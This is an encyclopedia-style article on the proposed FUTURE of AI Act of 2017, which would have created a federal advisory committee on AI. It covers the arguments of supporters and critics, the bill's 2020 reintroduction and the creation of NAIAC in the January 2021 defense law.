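# Proposals for a US federal advisory committee on artificial intelligence (2017–2018) and what became of them

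## The FUTURE of AI Act of 2017: its background and its text

The FUTURE of AI Act was a bill in the US Congress that would have required the Secretary of Commerce to set up a committee of outside experts to advise the government on artificial intelligence (AI). Its name stands for "Fundamentally Understanding the Usability and Realistic Evolution of Artificial Intelligence". Three senators and seven representatives, from both parties, introduced it on December 12, 2017. The bill died in committee, and its Senate sponsors reintroduced it in 2020. In January 2021, Congress passed a different law creating a related body, the National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee (NAIAC), which still exists, at least formally.

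The 2017 bill would have created the Federal Advisory Committee on the Development and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence. The committee would have studied AI, held meetings and written a report with recommendations, but it would have had no authority over companies that built or sold AI.

### Federal advisory committees

A federal advisory committee is a body that includes people from outside the federal government and advises an agency or the President. In *The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA)*, Stuessy and Marchsteiner (2024) of the Congressional Research Service counted 1,021 of these committees in fiscal year 2023, including 264 at the Department of Health and Human Services. Statutes required 58% of them, and agencies and presidents had set up most of the rest on their own authority.

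The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA) has governed federal advisory committees since 1972. Congress passed it out of concern that committees had multiplied and that many worked inconsistently and out of public view. The current text, in the U.S. Code's *Federal Advisory Committees* (2024), still includes Congress's view that the number of new committees should be kept "to the minimum necessary".

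Under FACA, a committee may not meet or act until its charter has been filed. This short document gives the committee's objectives, the official it reports to, the agency that supports it, its estimated yearly cost and the expected number of meetings. Meetings must be announced in advance in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, and anyone may attend or submit a statement. The committee must keep detailed minutes and let the public inspect its papers. An agency head can close part of a meeting but must give the reasons in writing. The agency also has some control over meetings through a federal official, who must attend each one, can adjourn it at any time and must approve its agenda unless the committee advises the President.

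An advisory committee's membership must be "fairly balanced in terms of the points of view represented". When Congress creates a committee, it is supposed to write that balance into the statute, usually by reserving seats for particular groups.

A committee normally ends two years after it is established. The President and agencies can renew their own committees for two years at a time, and Congress can give a statutory committee any lifespan. Even a committee with no end date must file a new charter every two years, and it cannot do business until it does.

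The most important rule for the 2017 bill is that an advisory committee only advises, unless a statute or presidential directive provides otherwise. The President or a federal officer decides what action, if any, to take on the advice.

FACA does not apply to a committee made up entirely of federal officials, so it did not apply to the one body the government already had for AI.

### Federal AI bodies in 2017

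That body was the Subcommittee on Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence. It belonged to the National Science and Technology Council, through which the White House coordinates science policy across agencies. The council's Committee on Technology set it up in May 2016. The council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016) lists only government bodies as members of the subcommittee: seven White House offices and twenty departments and agencies, including Defense, Labor, the CIA and the Social Security Administration.

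The subcommittee was a coordinating body, charged with tracking the state of the art, spreading good practice among agencies, consulting on research priorities and advising the White House. It heard from outsiders in its first year. The White House science office ran five public workshops with universities and other groups in the summer of 2016 and collected 161 written responses to a request for comment, and the subcommittee drew on both for its report that October. But these were one-time consultations, and no professor, executive or union official had an ongoing role in its discussions. Because all the members were government officials, FACA's rules on open meetings and balanced membership did not apply.

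It is not clear how active the subcommittee still was when the bill was introduced. Garris, one of the subcommittee's co-chairs, wrote in *National Strategy on Artificial Intelligence* that its charter ran from May 6, 2016 to July 31, 2017, so the original charter had expired more than four months before the bill's introduction. The charter was evidently extended or revived, because the Government Accountability Office, the audit agency of Congress, still listed the subcommittee in *Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

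The sponsors described this situation as a vacuum. Senator Maria Cantwell's press release announcing the bill, *Cantwell, Bipartisan Colleagues Introduce Bill to Further Understand and Promote Development* (2017), stated that the country had no federal policy on AI and that "no part of the federal government has ownership of the advancement of this technology". The first claim was overstated. In October 2016 the Obama administration had published a strategic plan for AI research and a policy report with 23 recommendations, followed in December by a report on automation and the economy. The claim about ownership was more accurate, because a subcommittee that coordinates twenty agencies does not put any of them in charge.

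### The sponsors and their reasons

Senators Maria Cantwell of Washington and Ed Markey of Massachusetts, both Democrats, and Todd Young, a Republican from Indiana, sponsored the Senate bill, S. 2217. John Delaney, a Democrat from Maryland, introduced the House version, H.R. 4625, with Pete Olson, a Republican from Texas. Delaney and Olson co-chaired the House AI Caucus, an informal group of members interested in AI. Democrats Ted Lieu, Ro Khanna, Emanuel Cleaver, Mark DeSaulnier and Michael Doyle also cosponsored the House bill from the start. ProPublica, which tracked bills in Congress, eventually listed eight cosponsors for it, six of them Democrats.

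The sponsors wanted the committee for different reasons. Cantwell and Young talked mostly about growth. Delaney, a former entrepreneur, compared AI to the steam engine and the transistor. He expected its effect to be positive overall, but thought that disruption on that scale would call for new policy and that the work should start early. Markey was the most worried, and his statement in the release warned of "potentially broad negative impacts on our workforce and our privacy". They could all support an advisory committee because it committed nobody to a view of what the government should eventually do.

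At a Washington Post conference on AI, Young acknowledged that members of Congress were not equipped to deal with all the issues the technology raised, GeekWire reported. Cantwell compared the moment to the early days of the internet and drones, when policymakers could not yet tell how people would use them. On this account, the committee was a way for Congress to get expertise it lacked.

### Priorities and definitions

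The House text, U.S. Congress' *FUTURE of Artificial Intelligence Act of 2017* (2017), is short. The U.S. Congress draft for the Senate has the same provisions. Both open with a "sense of Congress", which is a statement of opinion without legal force. It names four priorities for the committee's guidance:

- a climate of investment and innovation that keeps the United States competitive
- the growth, restructuring and other changes that AI may bring to the workforce
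- the unbiased development and application of AI
- the privacy rights of individuals

The bill then defines its terms, and its definition of AI is very broad. It has five parts, and a system that fits any of them counts as AI. The first covers artificial systems that can work in changing, unpredictable conditions with little human supervision, or that learn from experience. The others cover systems that think like humans; systems that act like humans, for instance by passing the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation; techniques such as machine learning that approximate a cognitive task; and systems that act rationally in pursuit of goals.

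The bill also distinguishes two kinds of AI. Narrow AI addresses a specific application, such as translation, image recognition or driving a car. Artificial general intelligence is a "notional future" system whose apparently intelligent behavior is at least as advanced as a person's across the range of cognitive, emotional and social behavior. The committee was to advise on both. This was unusual for 2017, given that the 2016 White House report had said machines were very unlikely to reach broad human-level intelligence within twenty years.

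The Act's loose definitions mattered much less than they would in a law that imposed duties, where people would need to know whether the duties applied to them. These definitions applied only within the Act, where they set out what the committee could study, and the committee could revise them. Weaver (2018), a lawyer who wanted AI regulation and hoped the bill would lead to it, joked in *Everything Is Not Terminator* that a good lawyer could fit a Magic 8 Ball, a toy that gives random answers to questions, into the first part of the definition of AI. He still thought a broad definition was sensible while experts disagreed about what AI was, and he praised the committee's power to revise it as a guard against the text going out of date. He called the separate definition of general intelligence "nice but unnecessary".

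### What the committee was to study

The bill lists ten subjects for advice and twelve narrower questions for study, with a catch-all for anything else the committee thought appropriate. The two lists overlap a good deal.

Many of the committee's topics were economic. It was to study how to encourage public and private investment, whether automation would destroy or create jobs, how education should change, and whether AI itself could help retrain displaced workers quickly. It was also to study international competition and the benefits of AI for rural communities and for people of all social and economic classes.

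A second group of questions concerns rights and law. The committee was to examine who is responsible when an AI system breaks the law, how AI affects privacy, and whether the technology had outpaced consumer protection rules. The bill is most detailed on bias. It directs the committee to consider how training data is selected and processed, diversity among developers, and where organizations use the systems and what harm could result. It also covers ethical standards and ethics training for engineers.

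The remaining items cover the open sharing of data and research, and the government's use of AI to handle large data sets and save money in fields such as health care and disaster recovery.

Neither list mentions military uses of AI or AI safety in the sense of accidents or loss of control. The National Science and Technology Council had covered each under its own heading in 2016. The committee could still have studied both under the catch-all.

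### Members, meetings, money and deadlines

The Secretary of Commerce would have appointed nineteen voting members, all with expertise in workforce development, ethics, privacy, AI or computer science. The bill divided the seats as follows:

| Group | Voting seats | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Academic or research community | 5 | none |
| Private industry | 6 | at least one from a small business |
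| Civil society | 6 | at least two from civil liberties or civil rights groups |
| Labor organizations | 2 | none |

The bill gave no group a majority of the nineteen seats. Industry and academia together had eleven, and civil society and labor had eight. The bill also required the members to come from different parts of the country. The senior Democrat and senior Republican on each chamber's commerce committee would have advised the Secretary on the choices, but they had no veto, and the Secretary alone would have picked the chair from among the members.

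The Secretary would have had to appoint at least one nonvoting member from each of eight federal bodies: the Departments of Labor, Education, Transportation and Justice, the National Science Foundation, the Federal Trade Commission, the Commerce Department's own National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and the National Science and Technology Council. The new committee would thus have had a link to the Council, the parent body of the White House subcommittee. The Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies, which sat on the subcommittee, were not guaranteed seats. Weaver would have reserved voting seats for programmers and lawyers. He also questioned the choice of Commerce as the host and thought that Justice, Labor or Defense might each have been a better one.

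The committee had to meet in person at least twice a year and remotely at least once every two months. Members could claim travel expenses, but the bill did not mention a salary. The Secretary was to pay for the committee from funds already available to the Department of Commerce, as the bill set aside no new money. The committee could also solicit donations from private persons and organizations, but these could cover no more than half of its spending in any year.

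The donation clause is in tension with FACA, which directs Congress to protect a new committee's advice from undue influence by special interests or by the official who appoints the members. The bill's only such protections were the division of seats and the ceiling of one half. *Congress Takes Aim at the FUTURE of Artificial Intelligence*, a note to clients from the law firm Blank Rome, pointed out that the donors could include organizations with a stake in the development of AI.

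The committee's main product would have been a report of its findings and recommendations, due to the Secretary and Congress within 540 days (about eighteen months) of the law's enactment. Darrell West and John Allen of the Brookings Institution later asked for 180 days instead. After receiving the report, the Secretary would have had 90 days to review it and send Congress "such recommendations as the Secretary may have". When a committee advises the President, FACA requires the President to tell Congress within a year what will follow from its public report, including the reasons for any inaction, but it puts no such duty on a Secretary. The bill would have required a quicker review, although a Secretary with no recommendations could have complied without explaining why.

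The bill did not specify how long the committee would last, so FACA's two-year limit would have applied. The committee would have had at least six months left after its report was due, enough time to answer questions about the report but not to become a permanent source of advice.

### What the committee could not do

The bill gave the committee power to hold hearings, take testimony, receive evidence, organize conferences, set up subcommittees, and make agreements with outside experts. It could send recommendations to Congress and any federal agency without going through the Secretary. It could also issue "reports, guidelines, and memoranda", but the text did not make the guidelines binding.

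The committee could not make rules, license products or developers, or impose penalties. It had no subpoena power, so a company could have declined to testify or hand over documents. According to Nextgov's *Congress wants to set the stage for AI regs*, the sponsors consulted several organizations while drafting the bill, including the libertarian think tank R Street, which urged them not to create a commission with its own rulemaking authority. Caleb Watney of R Street argued that people knew too little about how AI would develop for any specific rule to have its intended effect.

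Several accounts of the bill nevertheless suggested that Congress was about to regulate the industry. Blank Rome told developers that the bill was the "first major step toward comprehensive regulation of the AI tech sector". The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, called the proposed body an oversight committee in EPIC's *algorithmic transparency policy* (2017), which also mentioned a separate plan by Senator Brian Schatz for an independent AI commission. The trade publication Healthcare Innovation called the advisory committee a commission in its headline, *Legislators Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Create Artificial Intelligence Commission*. The Hill's *Lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI legislation* (2017) was closer to the text, describing the bill as an effort to bolster the development of AI.

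The sponsors caused some of the confusion. Senator Maria Cantwell said in her release that the bill made the Department of Commerce responsible for leading government policy on AI, and Healthcare Innovation repeated the claim. The bill has no such clause. It would have had the Secretary of Commerce appoint a committee and review a report, without changing the powers of any other department.

The Act could still have led to regulation, but only if Congress passed a second law. The committee was to consider legal responsibility and gaps in consumer protection, and could recommend new laws. Weaver hoped it would recommend a dedicated AI regulator, but acknowledged that the Act "will not directly result in AI regulation".

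## The case for and against the committee, 2018–2020

Four months after the sponsors introduced the bill, Darrell West and John Allen of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, endorsed it. West ran its Center for Technology Innovation and Allen was the institution's president. In *How artificial intelligence is transforming the world*, West and Allen (2018) made the advisory committee one of nine recommendations on AI policy. The other eight were better access to data for researchers, more public money for unclassified AI research, new forms of digital education and job training, work with state and local officials, regulation of broad objectives instead of specific algorithms, serious attention to complaints of bias, human oversight of AI systems, and penalties for malicious uses along with better cybersecurity.

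Their case for the committee is only four paragraphs long, and most of it describes the bill. They argued that federal officials needed to think about how to deal with AI, including problems such as data access and discrimination, for the country to get the technology's full benefits. They did not discuss who should sit on the committee, why the Department of Commerce should host it, or whether the government could get the same advice in another way.

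The proposal fits well with West and Allen's advice on regulation. They thought governments should set broad goals for AI and adopt policies that promote them, instead of opening up "black boxes" to see how particular algorithms work. They cited the European Union as a cautionary example. Its General Data Protection Regulation, due to take effect the following month, restricted automated decisions about people and let them contest such decisions. West and Allen expected that a strict reading of the rules would hold back self-driving cars in Europe, because the cars depend on detailed location data. An advisory committee could help a government choose its goals and suggest laws to reach them. It would have been much less useful for inspecting algorithms, because it had no power to demand a company's code.

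The committee does not seem to have been a priority for West. On April 25, 2018, the day after the Brookings report came out, he testified before Congress's Joint Economic Committee. *How the Innovation Economy Leads to Growth* (West, 2018) listed six steps the country should take, including more federal research funding, a national data strategy and better science education. West cited the Brookings report and repeated its advice on research funding and data, but left out the advisory committee. The hearing was about economic growth, which may explain the omission, although Cantwell and Young had presented the committee largely as a way to promote growth.

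Amazon helped pay for the Brookings report. Allen was a director of Spark Cognition and an adviser to Amida Technology, both of which worked in fields the report covers. Brookings disclosed all this at the end of the report and said the conclusions were the authors' own. These interests probably had little effect on what the report says about the committee, which the sponsors had already proposed and which would have imposed nothing on companies. They matter more for the argument against regulating specific algorithms, because Amazon and other technology companies stood to gain from it.

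### A report in 180 days

West and Allen proposed one change to the bill. They wanted the committee to report within 180 days of enactment instead of 540, because AI was advancing so quickly. They wrote that "waiting nearly two years" would mean missed opportunities and inaction on important issues.

If the bill had become law on the day it was introduced, December 12, 2017, the 180 days would have ended on June 10, 2018 and the 540 days on June 5, 2019. The longer wait is slightly under eighteen months, so "nearly two years" overstates it. The phrase is accurate only if the wait includes the Secretary's 90-day review, which would have ended on September 3, 2019. West and Allen did not propose shortening that review.

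A more serious weakness of West and Allen's amendment is that its deadline, like the bill's, ran from enactment and so included the time needed to set up the committee. The Secretary would have had to choose all the members and file a charter before the committee could meet. If this had taken three months, the committee would have had about fifteen months left under the bill but only three under the amendment. The bill's minimum meeting schedule would have required only one or two remote meetings in those three months, and perhaps none in person.

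West and Allen did not suggest giving the committee less to do in exchange, so it would still have had to cover every subject listed in the bill. An early interim report on a few urgent questions, or a deadline that ran from the members' appointment, would have addressed their worry about delay more safely.

### Support from industry and academia

The bill had some academic support from the start. Senator Maria Cantwell's press release included an endorsement from Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, who called the bill "very thoughtful and timely". He considered expertise critical to making wise AI policy.

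Some companies liked the bill because it would not regulate them. In May 2018, Don Erickson, chief executive of the Security Industry Association, a trade group, wrote to Olson, Cantwell and Young to express strong support. In its *Letter of Support for the FUTURE of Artificial Intelligence Act* (2018), the association agreed with what it took to be the bill's premise, that the country could become more competitive in AI through "non-regulatory means" that encouraged the association's members to invest in research.

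BSA | The Software Alliance, a trade group whose members included IBM, was friendly to several AI proposals. Its chief executive, Victoria Espinel, testified at a Senate hearing on AI the day the sponsors introduced the bill. According to the printed hearing record, the Senate Commerce Committee's *Digital Decision-Making* (2019), she called a lack of understanding of what AI was and did one of the biggest barriers to it. She cited the hearing itself and a different bill, which Senator Brian Schatz was preparing, as examples of work that would help. She also objected to any rule that would force companies to give the government their source code or algorithms. BSA (2020) praised Cantwell, Young and Markey by name when their reintroduced bill came before the Senate Commerce Committee in July 2020.

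At the 2017 hearing, Young asked the witnesses to send him ideas for what the advisory committee should study. Some of their testimony was already relevant to its design. Edward Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton, said the existing White House subcommittee on AI could be a focal point for coordination among agencies. That subcommittee, however, had no members from outside the government. Felten and Dario Gil of IBM also advised the senators not to base policy on artificial general intelligence, which they thought was at least decades away. But under the bill, the committee would advise on both general and narrow AI.

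### Calls for something stronger

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) wanted binding rules. In a letter that the Senate Commerce Committee printed with the hearing, three EPIC staff members wrote that Congress "must regulate AI to ensure accountability and transparency". They gave examples of secret scoring systems already in use: courts relied on commercial risk scores that defendants could not challenge, US Customs and Border Protection assigned risk assessments to travelers, and the company Universal Tennis rated young athletes by an undisclosed method. They thought testing a system's inputs and outputs was not enough, because programmers can easily design software that evades tests.

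The letter does not mention the Cantwell bill. EPIC's *Support for Bills Establishing Oversight of AI Grows in Congress*, a short news item, links her bill and Schatz's plan to the group's campaign for algorithmic transparency but does not formally endorse either.

EPIC's position points to a common worry about advisory bodies, that a study can take the place of a rule. West and Allen described a New York City bill that would originally have required companies to publish the source code of algorithms that city agencies used. After critics objected, the bill's author, councilman James Vacca, dropped the requirement and settled for a task force that would study the subject and report by late 2019. West and Allen noted that some observers already expected the task force not to go far enough.

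At a conference in March 2018, the same week that an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian in Arizona, Young urged caution about regulating AI. Jack Clark of OpenAI, then a non-profit research company, told the audience that government had a clear role to play in areas such as autonomous vehicles. Young wanted to better understand which policies the country needed "before we overregulate it", GeekWire reported.

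This is a good answer for questions on which little was known, such as how many jobs AI would destroy or create, but it is less convincing for EPIC's examples. Courts and agencies were already using those systems on people, and Congress could have required them to disclose how the scores worked without waiting for a committee's report.

Schatz, a Democrat from Hawaii, proposed a body with a larger role. He announced at the December hearing that he would introduce a bill to create an independent federal commission that would ensure the country adopted AI "in the best interest of the public". By his count, at least sixteen federal agencies governed the use of AI. The commission would have served as a resource for them and coordinated their work. He warned that without it they would fight over territory and produce outdated, inconsistent rules.

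Schatz also wanted the commission to take on hard ethical questions. Employers may not ask applicants about their religion or marital status, for example, but they can buy software that infers such facts from social media. He said it was not yet clear where the law drew the line. He did not say at the hearing whether the commission could make its own rules, and he told the witnesses that nobody in the Senate was talking about "European style regulation".

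In September 2018, Schatz and three other senators introduced a more modest AI bill, the AI in Government Act, which would have created an Emerging Technology Policy Lab. BSA (2018) welcomed the bill and expected the lab to help agencies find uses for AI.

### R Street and the Office of Technology Assessment

The proposed committee would have no rulemaking power, as the R Street Institute had wanted, but the institute still doubted that it would work. In *Washington's growing AI anxiety*, Zach Graves, the institute's director of technology policy, praised the sponsors for their moderation but raised several objections. The sponsors do not appear to have answered him publicly, but the bill and their earlier statements partly address his objections.

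Graves objected first to the definition of AI. Experts could not agree on one, and he feared that later laws would copy whatever Congress wrote first, which could lead to confused regulation. He also thought the definition unnecessary, since the committee could change it for its own use. Weaver had seen that power as a safeguard, but it would not have addressed Graves's main concern, because the committee's changes would not have altered the wording that other lawmakers might copy.

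He also thought the committee had too much to do. It would have had a year and a half to study more than a dozen technical issues, and only five of its nineteen voting members had to be academics. He doubted that such a group could produce deep analysis. He proposed specialized committees in different agencies instead. The Department of Justice might have one on using AI to assess the risk defendants pose, the General Services Administration one on government services, and the Department of Labor one on displaced workers. He accepted that they might duplicate some of each other's work.

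The bill offered some help by letting the committee form subcommittees and bring in outside experts. Cantwell seems to have thought more technical expertise was needed. At the March 2018 conference, she said the government was missing some "technology oomph" and that she would also like an AI engineering institute modeled on the federally funded Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University.

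Graves thought eighteen months was too short for the bill's list of subjects, while the Brookings authors, West and Allen, thought it was too long given the pace of the technology. Narrower committees might have satisfied both sides, since a group with one subject can report sooner. A 180-day deadline alone would have worsened the problem Graves described.

His last objection was about whom the committee would serve. Congress writes the laws on AI and oversees how agencies use it, so he wanted Congress to build its own expertise first by reviving the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA). Congress created the OTA in 1972 as an in-house agency to help it anticipate developments in science and technology. The Washington Examiner's *Restoring Congress’s Brain* credits the idea to Emilio Daddario, a Democratic representative from Connecticut who became the office's first director. Congress closed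 it in 1995 as part of budget cuts made while Newt Gingrich was Speaker of the House.

In January 2018, R Street Institute's *Bring in the nerds* announced a longer paper by Graves and his colleague Kevin Kosar on reviving the Office of Technology Assessment. Graves pointed out that the office had run effectively for years, was bipartisan by design and had no regulatory powers. The law that created it was still in force.

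When they introduced the bill, two of the House sponsors had claimed that the committee would help Congress too. Delaney said it would get both Congress and the executive branch engaged, and Olson said it would empower Congress to deal with problems caused by AI. Congress would have received the committee's report, but a member of the President's cabinet would have chosen the committee's members, and the committee might have lapsed a few months after reporting. OTA, by contrast, would have been a standing office that lawmakers could consult whenever a new question came up.

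The idea of reviving OTA gained supporters over the next two years. R Street Institute's *Time to Reeducate Congress About Science and Technology* lists the presidential candidates Elizabeth Warren and Andrew Yang among them, and mentions that Congress had ordered an outside study of its needs in the fall of 2018. A rival option was to expand the technology assessment team that the Government Accountability Office had set up. *Science, Technology, and Democracy*, a policy brief from Harvard's Ash Center, compares the two options and recommends doing both, with each body specializing in different work.

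### What changed in *Turning Point*

West and Allen (2020) returned to the subject in *Turning Point*, a book published on July 28, 2020. According to the publisher's summary, they recommended "advisory boards at federal agencies", along with ethical principles, stronger government oversight, outside audits to reduce bias in algorithms and tighter privacy requirements.

A review published by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, describes the book's proposals for government in more detail. The agency boards would consist of "relevant stakeholders", and the government would carry out formal AI impact assessments, which generally study whom a system might affect, and how, before an agency relies on it. West and Allen also wanted Congress to restore the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) so that it could evaluate AI and other new technologies. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology,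 also reported their calls for impact statements and the return of OTA. Brookings later argued for the office separately in *It is time to restore the US Office of Technology Assessment*.

In 2018, West and Allen had backed a single committee at the Department of Commerce that would cover all of AI and report once. On these accounts, by 2020 they still wanted outside advice, but from boards at individual agencies. Neither the publisher nor the Cato reviewer mentions a single national committee or a 180-day deadline among the book's proposals, although the Senate Commerce Committee had taken up the reintroduced FUTURE of AI Act only six days before publication.

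Their new position was close to Graves's in 2018, when he asked for specialized committees and a revived OTA, though there is no sign that they got it from him. They had also clearly become more willing to have someone examine particular systems. In 2018 they had warned governments against trying to see exactly how specific algorithms operate, and now they favored audits and impact assessments. The two views are compatible, because an auditor can measure whether a system treats groups differently without reading its code.

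Reviewing West and Allen's book for *Science & Technology Studies*, Robles and Mallinson found its regulatory recommendations specific but limited in depth. They noted that the book called for a balance between innovation and regulation without explaining how to strike it. The proposal for agency boards has a similar gap. Separate boards could give each agency more relevant advice than one general committee, but they could also give conflicting advice, the kind of inconsistency Schatz had wanted his commission to prevent. Neither summary of the book explains who would resolve the conflicts.

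## From the dead bill to the law of January 2021

The 2017 bill made almost no progress in either chamber. The Senate version, S. 2217, was referred to the Senate Commerce Committee on the day it was introduced, and Congress recorded no further action on it. The House version, H.R. 4625, went to six committees because it covered so many subjects within their responsibilities. Its last recorded action came on May 22, 2018, when it went to the House Science Committee's Subcommittee on Research and Technology. No vote followed, and both versions died when that Congress ended in January 2019.

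The government set up two other AI bodies in the meantime. In May 2018 the White House announced the Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence, a group of senior officials from the main research agencies, under the National Science and Technology Council. It outranked the Council's existing AI subcommittee but likewise had no outside members. In August 2018 Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence through the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the yearly defense policy law. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired the fifteen-member commission. It included outside experts and so came closer to what Cantwell and Delaney had proposed, but it was temporary and focused mainly on security and defense.

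Section 238 of the same defense law also contains a five-part definition of AI for the Department of Defense that closely follows the one in the FUTURE of AI Act, in places word for word. Zach Graves of the R Street Institute had feared that later laws would copy the bill's definition. This seems to have happened even though the bill never passed.

### The 2020 version

Cantwell, Young and Markey reintroduced the bill in the Senate as S. 3771 on May 20, 2020. Cantwell was by then the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, which gave her more influence over its agenda.

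Most of the bill's provisions stayed the same. *The FUTURE of AI Act* (2020), a section-by-section summary from the Office of Senator Maria Cantwell, describes nineteen voting members appointed by the Secretary of Commerce and a limit on private donations, both as in the 2017 bill. One useful change was that the committee would have had eighteen months from its own establishment to report, whereas the earlier bill's 540 days ran from enactment. The sponsors did not adopt the 180-day deadline that West and Allen had asked for.

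The new version also covered more subjects. According to the summary in BillSponsor's *FUTURE of Artificial Intelligence Act of 2020* (2020), the committee would have advised on smart cities and on individual civil rights, including whether some uses of AI should face "additional controls, oversight, or limitations".

The sponsors reintroduced the bill in May 2020. The Senate Commerce Committee's announcement, *Cantwell, Bipartisan Colleagues Introduce Bill to Promote Development And Understanding* (2020), listed the same four priorities as the 2017 bill. The committee approved the bill with an amendment on July 22. Its announcement of the vote, *Cantwell Bill Promoting Development and Understanding of Artificial Intelligence Passes Commerce Committee* (2020), added a fifth priority, the use of AI in law enforcement and security. It also omitted the sponsors' mistaken claim, repeated in May,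 that the bill put the Department of Commerce in charge of AI policy.

The Benton Institute's *Committee Approves Bills, Nominations* (2020) lists three amendments alongside the bill, one from Cantwell and two from a Senator Scott. Rick Scott, a Florida Republican, drafted one that would have removed payment for members' travel expenses (U.S. Senate, 2020). Without that money, people from small organizations would have found it harder to attend the in-person meetings. It is not clear whether the committee adopted the amendment.

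Business groups supported the bill. On the eve of the Senate committee's vote, Quaadman (2020) wrote to its leaders on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce's Technology Engagement Center, expressing "strong support" for S. 3771. He thought the advisory committee would involve all the main interest groups and help the country benefit from AI and reduce its risks. His letter also backed S. 3891, a bill by the Colorado Republican Cory Gardner to fund AI research and encourage voluntary standards, which the Senate committee approved at the same session. BSA also welcomed both bills, but it most wanted NIST to bring companies and others together to write a framework for managing AI's risks.

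In the House, Pete Olson, one of the original sponsors, introduced a related bill, H.R. 7559, with Jerry McNerney, a California Democrat, on July 9, 2020. Delaney had left Congress by then. LegiScan's *FUTURE of Artificial Intelligence Act of 2020* (2020) shows that, unlike in the Senate version, the Director of the National Science Foundation would have set up the advisory committee, which would have advised the President. The bill went only to the House Science Committee, instead of to six committees, but got no further. ProPublica's *FUTURE of Artificial Intelligence Act of 2020* (2020) shows no action on S. 3771 after its Senate committee approved it in July, and the full Senate never voted on it.

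### How a research bill became law

The advisory committee that Congress did create came from a different bill, the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act, H.R. 6216. Eddie Bernice Johnson, the Texas Democrat who chaired the House Science Committee, introduced it on March 12, 2020, with Frank Lucas of Oklahoma, the committee's senior Republican. Olson and McNerney were among its first cosponsors.

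H.R. 6216, the *National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020* (U.S. Congress, 2020), was mainly about research. It would have started a government-wide research program, the National AI Initiative. An Initiative Office in the White House science office would have run the program day to day, and a committee of officials would have coordinated the agencies. The bill also provided for a network of research institutes and authorized money for AI work at several agencies. NIST's share was to grow from $64 million in fiscal year 2021 to $93.7 million in 2025.

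One section of this much larger plan dealt with the outside advisory committee. The House Science Committee's one-page summary, *H.R. 6216, the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020* (2020), presents the advisory committee as a way to inform the agencies' strategic plan for AI. The bill required the committee of officials to consider the advisory committee's recommendations, along with other reports and the views of universities, states and industry.

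As a separate bill, H.R. 6216 got no further than the FUTURE of AI Act. LegiScan's *National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020* (2020) records only its referral to the House Science Committee. Its supporters found a faster route through the NDAA, which Congress had passed 59 years in a row. On July 1, 2020, the House Armed Services Committee met to amend that year's version. Kendra Horn, an Oklahoma Democrat who also sat on the Science Committee, offered an amendment based on H.R. 6216, with additions such as the use of AI in responding to pandemics.

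The House Armed Services Committee (2020) grouped Horn's amendment with more than fifty others, on subjects as varied as botulinum vaccines and the supply of printed circuit boards. Two of the others contained recommendations from the National Security Commission on AI. That commission was less than two years old, so an advisory body could evidently get its ideas into legislation fairly quickly when members of Congress sponsored them.

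The House passed its NDAA on July 21 by 295 votes to 125, and the Senate passed a different version two days later by 86 to 14, according to Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET, 2020). The Senate version had no equivalent of H.R. 6216. The Computing Research Association, which had endorsed Johnson's bill, was lobbying to keep the House text in the final law, according to its *Update on AI Bills in Congress* (2020). The association was worried about President Trump's threat to veto the NDAA because it would rename military bases.

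The House text survived the negotiations between the two chambers, with changes. In December 2020 the House passed the final version by 335 votes to 78 and the Senate by 84 to 13, authorizing billions of dollars for AI research (CSET, 2020). Trump vetoed it on December 23. He objected that it would rename bases and did not repeal Section 230, the law that protects online platforms from liability for what their users post. The House overrode the veto on December 28 by 322 votes to 87, and the Senate did so on January 1, 2021 by 81 to 13. The National AI Initiative Act became law that day over Trump's veto, although some press accounts say that he signed it.

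### Section 5104 and the 2017 bill

Section 5104 of the new law created NAIAC. The U.S. Code's *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee* contains the section, which differs from the 2017 bill on most points of structure:

| | FUTURE of AI Act (2017) | Section 5104 (2021) |
|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the members | Secretary of Commerce | Secretary of Commerce |
| Whom the committee advises | Secretary of Commerce | The President and the Initiative Office |
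| Size | 19 voting members | No fixed number |
| Reserved seats | 5 academic, 6 industry, 6 civil society, 2 labor | None |
| Minimum meetings | Two a year in person, and one every two months remotely | None |
| First report | Within 540 days of enactment | Within one year of enactment |
| Later reports | None required | At least once every three years |
| Official response | Secretary reviews the report within 90 days and sends Congress any recommendations | None required |
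| Lifespan | FACA's normal two years | Exempt from the two-year limit |
| Law enforcement | No separate body | A mandatory subcommittee |
| Private donations | Up to half of yearly spending | No provision |

The two committees also had different jobs. The 2017 bill's committee was to study AI broadly and help Congress and the Secretary decide what to do about it. NAIAC advises on "matters related to the Initiative", and about half of its thirteen listed subjects concern the program itself, including its management, its balance of funding and whether its strategic plan is working. A research program, unlike a single study, needs periodic review, which explains why Congress made NAIAC a standing committee.

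The lack of reserved seats gives the Secretary much more freedom. NAIAC's members must represent a broad range of expertise, including from universities, companies, federal laboratories and nonprofit groups, among them civil rights and disability rights organizations. Section 5104 does not mention labor organizations, although NAIAC advises on the workforce, among other subjects, so a Secretary could appoint union officials or leave them out. The section also does not limit the number of members from industry, so only FACA's general rule that a committee must be fairly balanced restricts their share.

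The law requires the committee to advise on whether the Initiative deals adequately with safety and security, neither of which the 2017 bill listed as a separate subject. Bias, the subject the bill treated in most detail, appears by name only in the duties of the law enforcement subcommittee. That subcommittee must advise the President on police and other government use of facial recognition, access to data, possible abuses of the technology, and legal standards for privacy and civil rights. These duties are closer to EPIC's complaints about secret scoring systems than anything in the original bill, but the subcommittee can only give advice.

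The first report was due on January 1, 2022, one year after enactment. West and Allen had wanted it within 180 days of enactment, and the bill had allowed 540. The report goes to the President and ten committees of Congress.

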